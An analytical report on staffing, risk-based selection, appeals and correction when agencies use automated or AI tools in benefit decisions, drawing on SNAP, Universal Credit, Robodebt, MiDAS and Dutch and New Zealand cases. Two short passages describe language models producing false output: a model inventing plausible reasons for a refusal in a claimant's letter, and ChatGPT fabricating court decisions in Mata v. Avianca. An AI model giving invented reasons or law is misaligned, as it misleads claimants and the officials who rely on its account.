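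Route Fifty's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) reports that the department had begun using AI for appeals by September 2026. In late August, a legislative committee approved a proposal for a bill on transparency and bias in automated decisions. The legislature will consider it in the session that begins in February 2027. State senator Dina Neal, who recommended the proposal, objects that agencies have adopted AI without any law authorising them to, and has criticised the department for not asking claimants to consent before the tool handles their appeals.

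The legislature will need better evidence than the contract's 90 percent accuracy target provides. The state workers who judge the tool's decisions may agree with some of its mistakes if they read its ruling before reaching their own conclusion. The department has also tested the tool on old appeals, where the original ruling could have been wrong. Without an error rate for referees working alone, nobody can tell whether 90 percent accuracy would be an improvement.

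Nevada could answer these questions with the methods from the two trials. Experienced referees could compare old rulings with the tool's rulings without knowing which was which, as the reviewers did in Colorado. The department could also plant wrong legal references in some drafts, much as the Los Angeles researchers planted wrong suggestions.

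## The staff time that review takes

Suppose an agency uses a language model for a million decisions a year and has a person check each one. If each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, ten-minute checks take about 167,000 hours, or 104 full-time reviewers. Two-minute checks take about 33,000 hours, or 21 reviewers. At $40 an hour in wages and benefits, a ten-minute check costs $6.67 and a two-minute check costs $1.33.

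A reviewer can read about a page in two minutes. That is enough time to check the name, dates and amount in a draft letter against the agency's records and look up the regulation it cites. The reviewer may also have time to skim a list of the documents in the file, but not to read 80 pages of medical evidence and decide whether the draft's conclusion follows from it.

Even simple checks can take longer than two minutes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a state where experienced caseworkers spent up to five minutes checking only the income in a SNAP case, and about seven and a half minutes when they also checked other parts.

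A full review takes far longer. In Britain's Targeted Case Review programme, the Department for Work and Pensions re-examines existing claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An agent asks the claimant for evidence, reads it and interviews them by telephone. Agents averaged 1.07 reviews a day in the year to March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The programme spent about £358 million on 1.15 million reviews over three years, about £310 each.

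| Type of check | Time per decision | Reviewers for a million decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name, dates, amount and cited regulation | 2 minutes | 21 |
| Income only, in one US state | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 52 |
| Income and other parts of the case, in the same state | 7.5 minutes | 78 |
| Draft and a few documents from the file | 10 minutes | 104 |
| Full review with new evidence and an interview, in Britain | Most of a day | More than 4,000 |

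### Whether agencies can afford it

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". Budget cuts had left the department without the staff or contract support to do it, as Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). The department oversees SNAP, but Rojas was talking about AI agents that work on the department's computer networks, not about benefit decisions, which state employees make. He would let these agents run without a person only if they had minimal access and the department monitored them continuously.

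At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping a human in the loop. Phogat, too, was thinking mainly of security and argued that people remain responsible for what happens when they hand over something dangerous.

Benefits agencies are short of staff too, but they have less freedom to act on Rojas's advice. Federal law requires a public employee to make the decision in a SNAP case, so an agency can't leave it to software and can only reduce the time the employee spends on each case.

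Generative AI can also create more work for reviewers. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang report that managers in New Zealand told them an author used to do about 80 percent of the work on a document and a reviewer the other 20 percent, but generative AI has roughly reversed those shares. This can happen even if each review takes no longer. If drafting time falls from eight hours to half an hour and review still takes two hours, the reviewer's share rises from 20 to 80 percent. The reviewer's workload also grows if the author uses the saved time to write more, since the 16 drafts an author could now write in an eight-hour day would need 32 hours of review.

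Tate and Yang found that overloaded reviewers sometimes let problems through, and that many burn out or leave. Less experienced colleagues, who are more willing to trust the software, may then replace them. This evidence comes from a panel discussion and conversations with organisations, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Faster drafting doesn't increase the number of claims, so a benefits agency has some protection from reviewer overload unless it also cuts caseworkers' jobs.

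### How SNAP's penalty rewards extra checks

Many US states now have a strong financial reason to pay for reviews. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Starting in October 2027, the 2025 law will require most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of that cost. The national rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, and Blake reported that 35 states could have to contribute based on that year's figures. A Senate committee has backed a farm bill that would delay the change.

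A state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year would owe nothing at an error rate of 5.9 percent but $100 million at 6 percent. That sum would pay more than 1,500 reviewers for a year at $40 an hour.

The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments above a threshold, which was $56 a month in the 2024 fiscal year. If auditors picked the household whose clinic letter went missing, they would count its lost $90 a month as an error, so states have some reason to look for such letters. But the main rate leaves out people who were wrongly refused benefits. USDA measures those mistakes separately, and they don't trigger the penalty.

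This gives states a reason to demand more proof from claimants. If a caseworker doubts that a pay stub is current but approves the claim anyway, the state's error rate goes up if the figure is wrong. If the caseworker asks for another pay stub and the claimant can't get one in time, the agency refuses the claim and the rate stays the same, even if the claimant qualified. Kevin Thompson, the head of an investment firm, told Blake that stricter verification could save states money by making benefits harder to get, even for people entitled to them. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving SNAP altogether, according to Chohlas-Wood.

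### Four ways to ration review

An agency that can't check everything properly has to choose what to check. The table compares four options for an invented agency that makes a million decisions a year, of which 200,000 are adverse. Ten percent of the adverse decisions and 3.75 percent of the others are wrong, for a total of 50,000 errors. Each check takes ten minutes, and reviewers correct 60 percent of the errors in the decisions they check. Errors are three times as common in the cases the model selects as in decisions overall. To keep the example simple, it assumes that reviewers add no errors of their own.

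| Decisions checked | Number checked | Reviewers | Errors corrected | Errors corrected per reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every decision | 1,000,000 | 104 | 30,000 | 288 |
| Adverse decisions only | 200,000 | 21 | 12,000 | 576 |
| A random 2% | 20,000 | 2 | 600 | 288 |
| The 10% a model selects | 100,000 | 10 | 9,000 | 864 |

Checking every decision corrects the most errors and gives every claimant some protection. But the 21 reviewers who could spend ten minutes on each adverse decision could instead spend two minutes on every decision, and an agency short of money may prefer that so that it can say a person reviews everything. Claimants with complicated medical evidence would probably be better off with the ten-minute reviews of adverse decisions.

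Checking only adverse decisions directs staff to the people who stand to lose most. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies a similar rule to humanitarian aid software, trained only on invented data, which may refer people for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. However, checking only adverse decisions misses awards that are too low. The household that receives $679 instead of $769 has had its claim approved, so no reviewer would see its file unless the agency also checked approvals in which the claimant had reported a deduction and received none.

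Reviewing a random sample of decisions corrects few errors but lets an agency estimate how common they are. If 5 percent of decisions contain errors, a sample of 2,000 would usually give an estimate within one percentage point of the true rate. Checking the sample at ten minutes per decision would take about a fifth of one reviewer's year. With so few files to check, the agency could spend an hour or more on each and find errors that a quick check would miss.

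DWP uses samples in this way. In the year to March 2026, it sampled benefits that made up 91 percent of its benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). It estimated that officials' mistakes caused £1.1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments. A review programme that looked only for overpayments would miss more than half of the combined total. DWP also estimated that claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion because of their own errors, such as not reporting a change that would have increased their benefit.

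### A simulation of selected SNAP reviews

Using a model to select cases corrects the most errors per reviewer in the table, but only because the model is assumed to be good at finding errors. Chohlas-Wood's November 2026 simulation examines how much such a model might help states facing the SNAP penalty. It uses USDA records of cases that state auditors had re-examined in depth, which show the location and cause of each error, but no language model read any real case files.

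The simulation compares two ways of directing reviewers before the agency pays any benefits. In one, a predictive model trained on cases from 2022 and 2023 ranks 2024 cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones. Chohlas-Wood assumes that checking one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50 percent chance of correcting the errors there.

In the other, a language model compares the documents with what the caseworker entered and flags specific discrepancies. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the model flags 80 percent of the errors visible in the file and that 80 percent of its flags are real errors. Reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80 percent of the real errors they check.

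Twenty-seven jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) had error rates of 6 percent or more. Reviews guided by risk scores alone could bring 25 of them below that threshold, compared with 19 for AI flags alone and 26 for the two combined. In the typical jurisdiction, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combined approach. The reviews generally cost much less than the penalty they avoided.

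Much of the saving comes from the simulation's assumptions. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags and correct an average of 7.7 errors. A reviewer searching without flags can check only six parts of cases in that time, and would correct errors in just three of those parts even if all six had errors. Ten minutes per part also looks slow. The simulation treats earned and unearned income as separate parts, so checking both takes 20 minutes, but caseworkers in the real state checked both in under five. If searches were four times faster and just as effective, the sevenfold cost difference would fall to less than twofold in a state that needed only the flags.

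The assumed detection rate may also be too high for documents that a caseworker has overlooked, because AI checkers often miss omissions in doctors' notes. Chohlas-Wood tested other assumptions, including lower detection rates and faster searches, and the combined approach remained cheaper in most jurisdictions. The simulation doesn't measure delays, extra requests for documents or wrongful refusals, which matter most to claimants.

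### Britain's test on Universal Credit

DWP is testing an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions. Two years earlier, the minister Andrew Western told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scoring to choose cases for Targeted Case Review, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024).

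DWP has good reason to want a better way of choosing which claims to review. It had been selecting them with simple rules, plus some at random. Of the 923,630 claims it reviewed in the year to March 2025, 20 percent contained an error, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). About 736,000 people went through a review that found nothing wrong. A random sample for DWP's annual statistics found errors in 24 percent of claims. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two percentages are hard to compare, because the sample counts errors as small as 10p while the reviews look for larger ones.

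If a model doubled the share of reviews that found an error, DWP could find the same number of errors while putting only about 282,000 people through an unnecessary review. Or it could do the same number of reviews and find more errors, but that would spare fewer claimants an unnecessary review.

The main concern is that a model may pick some groups unfairly. Since 2022, DWP has used another model to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments for people who can't wait for their first regular one. DWP found it about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk. But it flagged requests from people aged 45 or over and from non-UK nationals more often than was justified by the fraud that caseworkers later confirmed. DWP had enough data to test only age among the nine characteristics protected by equality law. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive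 DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* also points to disparities by relationship status and reported illness in DWP's models, including pilots.

The advances model has one safeguard that other agencies could copy. DWP mixes the requests it flags with randomly chosen ones and removes the risk scores, so caseworkers don't know why they are looking at a request. This makes it harder for them simply to follow the model, and the random requests show how much fraud it misses. The model's direct savings have been small, at less than £5 million over three years from about 7,000 rejected requests, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

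Outsiders still know little about the results for different groups. In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the outcomes were by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation and gave no breakdown, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). DWP's statement can be true even when a model selects a claim for review, because the agent who reviews it decides whether to refer it to the fraud team.

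A review can harm a claimant even if a human makes every decision. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence and may have their payments suspended if they miss the deadline. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose doctor had warned DWP that she was at risk of suicide. DWP started one review in August 2024, another less than three months after the first ended, and a third in November 2026, although it is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. An independent examiner upheld two of her complaints. Nothing in the article suggests that the new model selected her, but an agency that counts only its own staff time will underestimate the burden of selecting someone for review.

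For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through these reviews and concluded that their accounts raise significant questions about fair process.

### Delay as a harm

Claimants also wait while staff check their cases. Requests flagged by DWP's advances model took a median of one day longer than those approved automatically. Delays can get much longer if the review team is even slightly too small. If 1,050 cases arrive each working day and staff can check 1,000, the backlog reaches 5,000 after 100 working days, and each new case waits a week. That alone would use up the seven-day limit for the most urgent SNAP claims.

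*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) examines Missouri's SNAP call centres, which had too few staff to answer the phones. Applicants had to complete an interview, but many could not get through, and nearly half of the state's refusals were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a court found that this violated due process, even though no official or computer had misjudged those applicants' eligibility.

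SNAP applicants who hang up call again, which lengthens the queue, but the standard formula for staffing call centres assumes that they never do. Daw and colleagues built a mathematical model that includes these repeat calls and fitted it to data from the court case. At one centre, 52 staff faced about 2,900 calls a day, of which only about 620 came from new applicants, by the model's estimate. Callers who got through had waited almost two hours on average. The centre would need 194 staff to bring the average wait below a minute, compared with 125 under the standard formula.

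Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff. Daw and colleagues calculate that 50 would be enough if calls took half as long. A language model might help shorten calls by finding policies or writing up notes during the conversation. Requiring households to reapply once a year instead of every six months would reduce the number of calls.

Extra checks on claims can make these queues worse. They take up time that experienced staff could spend answering calls, and requests for more documents lead to more calls. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, one AI flag in five is false. A reviewer who can't dismiss a false flag using the case file alone may ask the household for another document. If the household can't get through to ask what to send, it may lose its benefits, and the state's payment error rate will not include that loss.

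## Notice, appeal and correction after a wrong decision

When a check before payment fails or never happens, the claimant has to get the mistake corrected afterwards, which depends first on the decision letter. The SNAP household whose medical costs went missing might read that it will receive $679 a month "based on your income and expenses". That is accurate but doesn't help the household find the mistake. A line reading "medical costs counted: $0" would show what had gone wrong, even if nobody at the agency had noticed.

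A usable notice sets out the facts and figures behind the decision, the rule the agency applied, and how to object and by what date. It should also disclose any part software played. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development has an internal standard that requires it to tell people when it has automated a specific decision, according to its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*. The standard also requires a person to review such a decision if someone challenges it.

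### Money and review during a dispute

Someone who can't pay the rent while they wait may give up a challenge they would have won. Under federal SNAP rules, a household that asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect, usually within ten days of the notice, can keep its old benefit until the ruling, but it has to repay the difference if it loses. This protection ends when the household's approved period of benefits runs out, so a household whose benefit falls when it reapplies receives the lower amount while it appeals.

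In Britain, a claimant cannot appeal against the suspension of a benefit, only against a later decision about entitlement. The charity CPAG explains in its advice on Universal Credit reviews that the remedy for a suspension is judicial review, a court case about whether the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) acted lawfully. Stevens, in *Risky business*, describes claimants who went without their benefit for months after DWP flagged them as a high fraud risk.

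In most systems, an official reviews the decision again before a tribunal does. This is cheaper than a hearing and should be quicker, but it can be slow. For Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, the time the Department for Work and Pensions took to reconsider a decision rose from 37 days in December 2023 to 71 in July 2024, according to figures from the minister Stephen Timms that Benefits and Work published. Reconsideration helps only if the official opens the file and is free to question the rule behind the decision.

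An independent tribunal can reject the policy itself, but its ruling normally settles only one person's case. The agency then has to look for everyone else with the same problem. Agencies have often skipped this step, although it would help the most people.

### Why appeals miss most errors

Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims, 5,000 of them wrongly. If 10 percent of the people wrongly refused appeal and 80 percent of those win, appeals correct 400 errors and leave 4,600. The share of errors corrected is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate, here 8 percent. The table shows what happens if the agency or the tribunal improves one part of the process.

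| Change | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 500 | 400 | 4,600 |
| Every one of these appeals succeeds | 500 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 1,000 | 800 | 4,200 |
| The agency searches for similar cases and finds 60% of the errors left | 500 | 3,160 | 1,840 |

A perfect tribunal would correct only 100 more errors. A mediocre search would correct 2,760.

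The assumed rates are close to some real ones. In Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers provide public health cover to older and disabled Americans, patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of refused requests for advance approval in 2023 and won at least partly in 81.7 percent of those appeals, according to the health policy organisation KFF. These rates cover all refusals, including correct ones, so they don't show how many of the people who never appealed would have won.

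The appeal rate was far lower for Australia's Robodebt scheme. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's 2022 report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The Canberra Times reported that the appeals tribunal rejected the scheme's central method in 431 cases and accepted it in 114. The 79 percent success rate is almost exactly the invented figure, but the tribunal ruled on the method only about once for every 800 people with a debt. These rulings undercount the people who objected, because others had their debts reduced by sending in payslips or asking for an internal review. Even so, the tribunal could not have repaired the scheme case by case.

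Appeals are much more useful as a warning of faults in the system. One well-reasoned ruling can reveal a fault that affects thousands of people, if someone with the power to fix it reads the ruling.

### Robodebt in Australia

Before 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services treated a mismatch between tax records and a claimant's declared income as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment. They contacted the claimant and, if that didn't explain the difference, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

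Robodebt treated a mismatch between income records as evidence of a debt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), software compared the annual income an employer had reported to the tax office with what the person had declared. The department told the person to explain any difference online. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the income evenly across the fortnights in the period. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit paid, and could add a 10 percent penalty.

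A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their income for the year would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would therefore count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing. The law based entitlement on income actually earned in each fortnight, so the method was both legally and arithmetically wrong.

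The planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters and told compliance officers to send people back to the website. Only about 40 percent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so it was clear that averaging would decide most cases by default. The department still began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain how the debts had been calculated.

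The Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Yet many people were in a position to stop the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and accepted the departments' assurances, which ministers then used to answer critics.

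When the tribunal rejected averaging, the department usually corrected that person's debt and kept using the method for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department avoided appealing to the second level, where, The Canberra Times notes, the cases would have become public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a significant 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable. In August 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice found averaging unlawful, but the government never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

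More caseworkers would have prevented many of the false debts only if they had been allowed to ask employers for pay records, as before, rather than instructed to apply the average. Human judgment was missing partly in the handling of claimants' files and partly much higher up, among officials who had good reason to suspect that the scheme was unlawful.

Two Federal Court cases forced the government to stop raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, almost three years after newspapers had widely reported false debts. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It could do this without waiting for each person to appeal because the fault was the same in every case and the department's records showed where it had used averaging. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

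The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to review and a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and that independent experts have access to the software's rules. It also wanted the government to pause debt recovery during a dispute, where the law allows, and to publish tribunal decisions with significant legal conclusions. Publishing those decisions would have made Robodebt much harder to continue, because claimants' advisers could have cited earlier rulings in later cases.

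### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency started using MiDAS in October 2013. When a claim and an employer's records differed, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account the person had stopped checking after finding work. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the system could make a finding of fraud by itself. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took the money, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

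Human involvement did not reliably prevent false accusations. The state later re-examined its fraud findings from the system's first two years. It had been wrong in 93 percent of the 22,000 automated findings and in 44 percent of the about 31,000 others, in which people had taken some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped. A worker who saw only an averaged income and an unanswered questionnaire would have had little reason to doubt the system.

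Michigan's managers could have suspended the system at any time, but they did not end fully automated fraud findings until August 2015, four months after claimants and their union sued in federal court.

By 2017, the state had refunded about $21 million, but the refunds did not compensate people who had gone bankrupt or lost their homes in the meantime. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, years after it had taken their money.

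### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials examined many childcare allowance files themselves and still made decisions that ruined families. The tax authority paid parents the allowance in advance and checked later whether they qualified. From 2013 it used a predictive model to score applications by risk, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review. The official did not learn why an application had scored highly, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The Dutch data protection authority found that it was unlawful and discriminatory for the model to use whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk.

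The model was only one cause. In 2014, an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the tax authority stopped the allowances of hundreds of its customers without first establishing that each one had done something wrong. Officials also read the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 in a year but could not prove they had paid a €500 contribution could have to repay the full €10,000. If officials decided that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused an affordable repayment plan.

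Appeals failed for a different reason than in Australia. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so a parent could read the notice, meet the deadline, make the right argument and still lose. Because almost no appeals succeeded, more appeals would have corrected almost nothing. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

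In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, also advised that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Managers set her advice aside. Officials could see the families' documents, but under the rule they applied, a small gap in those documents was enough to decide the case. A more accurate model would have selected different families, but officials would still have applied the same rule to them.

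In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent and had recognised about 40,000 parents by 2025. Larger claims required an individual assessment of what each family had lost, and many families waited years for one. An agency can send a flat payment as soon as it has identified a victim, but assessing the loss of a home or the breakdown of a marriage requires a person with time to listen. The government eventually did both, but it had far too few staff for the individual assessments.

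### New Zealand's wrongly suspended payments

In a more recent case in New Zealand, people had little time to respond and software probably enforced the deadline. A 2025 law requires people on certain benefits to confirm their circumstances at least every 52 weeks. They get 20 working days' notice, and the ministry must suspend payments if they miss the deadline, according to New Zealand Legislation's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill*. Checks began in March 2026 and will eventually cover about 330,000 people a year.

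The ministry had expected a third of those who replied to report a change, but about 80 percent did. Fewer people than expected used the online form. Replies piled up, and people who had answered on time had their payments suspended because staff had not processed their replies.

Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) gives the numbers:

| Who was affected | People | Arrears |
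|---|---:|---|
| People on a main benefit, suspended because of the backlog | 2,460 | NZ$390 on average |
| People on supplementary assistance, suspended because of the backlog | 11,990 | NZ$140 on average |
| Pensioners and veterans who lost winter energy payments because of a gap in the law | 16,270 | Up to NZ$301.06 |

The two groups affected by the backlog account for about a tenth of the 137,000 reviews the ministry had completed by September. Some suspensions ended before the next payment was due and cost the person nothing.

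Fleur Fitzsimons of the Public Service Association, a trade union, argued that if a rushed law change "processed by real people" could do this much damage, automation with less human oversight could do more. The union's statement, *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), also blames job cuts. Its description is only partly right, because people did process the changes, but under the design in the Ministry of Social Development's *Appendix 1*, a payment "automatically stops" at the review date if the person hasn't responded. The system most likely treated an unopened reply as no reply.

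The bill excused the ministry from completing a review if an automated system failed in the weeks before the deadline. It had no equivalent exception for a backlog of paperwork, although later regulations could add one. A rule that delayed suspension once a reply had arrived would have protected everyone who answered on time, even if no one had read their replies yet.

Ministers learned of the problem slowly. *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (Crimp, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon told Parliament he was confident nobody had lost payments through processing delays, then apologised a week later. To find out how many people the backlog had affected, the ministry checked 51,000 files individually. It then restored payments and paid arrears without requiring each person to appeal. The ministry finished the check within weeks of the apology, whereas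 Australia put off a similar search for years. Even at ten minutes a file, the check would have taken 8,500 hours, or more than five people working for a year.

Automation had a better record when it paid people. The ministry estimated that granting the winter energy payment by hand would take about 600 staff eight weeks. Britain is introducing its own confirmation checks for Universal Credit. Claimants must confirm or update their details online, and DWP may suspend payments and close the claim if they don't, according to Homeless Link. DWP will need enough staff to handle the changes people report.

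### Which lessons apply to generative AI

None of these four failures involved generative AI. Robodebt used fixed rules, which the Royal Commission described as extremely rigid, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. MiDAS was also mainly rule-based, and the Dutch tax authority used a predictive model alongside decisions by officials. New Zealand's ministry says that its automated decisions follow set criteria and are not generative AI. The cases therefore don't measure how often a language model makes mistakes, but they do show how agencies handle mistakes, which depends less on the software.

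Agencies in Australia, Michigan and New Zealand decided against claimants when a reply was missing or unread. Any agency that uses a language model to request documents could do the same. A claimant may not reply because the letter was confusing or went to an old address, so the agency should at least try to reach the person another way before it cuts a payment.

Searches for the people affected would be harder to repeat if a language model had caused the errors. Australia could identify these people because its software had applied the same formula to all of them. A language model's output varies, so correcting its instructions wouldn't reveal whom it had already harmed. An agency might have to reread every file to find them all.

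A partial search could still take little work. A SNAP agency could list every household that has an elderly or disabled member and a medical document on file but no medical deduction. Ordinary database software can do this if the agency labels documents when they arrive. Staff would then open only the listed files. The search would find losses caused by the model, a tired caseworker or a confusing form, and staff would not need to work out which one caused each loss.

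Agencies would also need to record which version of the model produced each summary and draft. Otherwise a tribunal that finds one bad summary cannot tell whether thousands of others came from the same version.

### Reasons written after the decision

Robodebt's notices gave no explanation, but people at least knew that something was missing. A language model can write an explanation that is clear, courteous and false. Suppose a caseworker refuses a disability claim because a medical form seems to be missing, and records only "refused, evidence". A model asked to write the letter may say that the claim failed because the claimant's condition does not limit their ability to work. The claimant then spends weeks getting a doctor's opinion on this point, when resending the form would have been enough.

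The caseworker should record the deciding fact, the rule and the documents they read before a model drafts the letter. The model can then put that record into plain language or another language, and a second person can compare the letter with the record. Asking the model for more detailed reasons wouldn't help if nobody had recorded them. The claimant should receive the original record along with the letter.

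Tribunals could encourage agencies to keep records as they make decisions by giving little weight to reasons that the agency cannot trace to those records. Courts in several countries are already wary of reasons that officials supply only after a challenge. Generative AI may produce new reasons on the same day as the decision, so the date alone won't show that they were written afterwards.

A model used in this limited way could considerably improve notices, many of which are hard to read now. An agency could test drafts by asking claimants what they think the decision was and what they would do next.

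### Software that helps claimants appeal

Claimants can use language models too. They could upload a notice and the documents they submitted, then ask which deductions the agency missed. The model might find overlooked medical costs in a minute and draft a hearing request. Fight Health Insurance, a service launched by the software engineer Holden Karau in 2024, already drafts appeals against denials by American health insurers.

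This kind of help addresses the low appeal rate, which is the main limit on how many errors appeals correct. If it raised the rate among the 5,000 wrongly refused people from 10 to 30 percent, and the same share of appeals succeeded, appeals would correct 1,200 errors instead of 400, leaving 3,800 uncorrected.

Correctly refused people would appeal more often as well. If the share of the other 95,000 who appeal rose from 2 percent to 6 percent with the software, total appeals would rise from 2,400 to 7,200. If each took a referee three hours, the 4,800 extra appeals would need nine more full-time referees. Without them, everyone would wait longer, including people with good cases. An agency that wants fewer appeals would do better to look for its own mistakes than to make appealing harder.

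A model that helps a claimant appeal may invent a legal rule, and people who rely on invented law can be penalised. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A claimant without a lawyer is less likely to notice an invented rule, and may drop a sound argument about a missing letter in favour of an impressive one about a regulation that does not exist. The safest use is probably to compare the documents the claimant sent with those the notice lists and point out any that are missing, which the claimant can check without knowing any law.

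## Pension and disability claims

A pension claim can depend on a job the claimant left 40 years ago, and a disability claim may rest on conflicting medical reports. Contribution records may have gaps that nobody noticed at the time. Many claimants are old or ill, and a new pensioner who is paid the wrong amount has no earlier, correct payment to compare it with.

Errors also last longer than in most other benefits, because a pension usually continues for life. An underpayment of £10 a week costs the pensioner £520 in a year and £10,400 over 20 years, before interest. This makes early checks more valuable. If a check on new awards finds one such error in every 1,000 files, it saves pensioners an average of £10.40 per file. For a benefit that lasts six months, the same check would save 26p per file.

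### State pensions in Britain

In September 2021 the National Audit Office reported that DWP had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion in total, with some errors going back to 1985. This is one of the largest known failures of its kind, and it came from people working mostly by hand, without generative AI.

Many of these pensioners were married women, who could get a higher pension based on their husband's contributions once he reached pension age. Others were widows or people over 80. Caseworkers were supposed to put a reminder on the file for dates such as the husband reaching pension age or the claimant's 80th birthday, and then act on it, but often they didn't. The National Audit Office blamed complicated rules, outdated computer systems and heavy reliance on caseworkers' own understanding, and thought these made some errors almost inevitable.

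Fairly simple software could have prevented many of these losses. If an agency holds both spouses' dates of birth and contribution records, a program can raise the pension on the right day without anyone having to remember. Requiring a second caseworker to approve each decision would have helped much less, because when nobody set a reminder, no decision was made for the second caseworker to approve.

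Another British error was in the contribution records themselves. Between 1978 and 2010, parents who stayed at home with children could get Home Responsibilities Protection, which reduced the number of years of contributions they needed for a full pension. Some parents who claimed child benefit before May 2000 did not give their National Insurance number, so their records did not show the protection. Software would not have fixed this, because even correct arithmetic on such a record gives too small a pension. The government has had to write to people who may be affected and ask them about their past.

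### Veterans' claims in the United States

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays compensation for disabilities connected with military service, based on a rating from 0 to 100 percent. In July 2026 Robert Orifici, a senior VA technology official, told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that VA's automation and AI pilots often produce incorrect information, which leaves examiners feeling like unpaid software testers. Some VA employees had reported these faults, according to Robles's *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (2026). Budzinski also said that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025.

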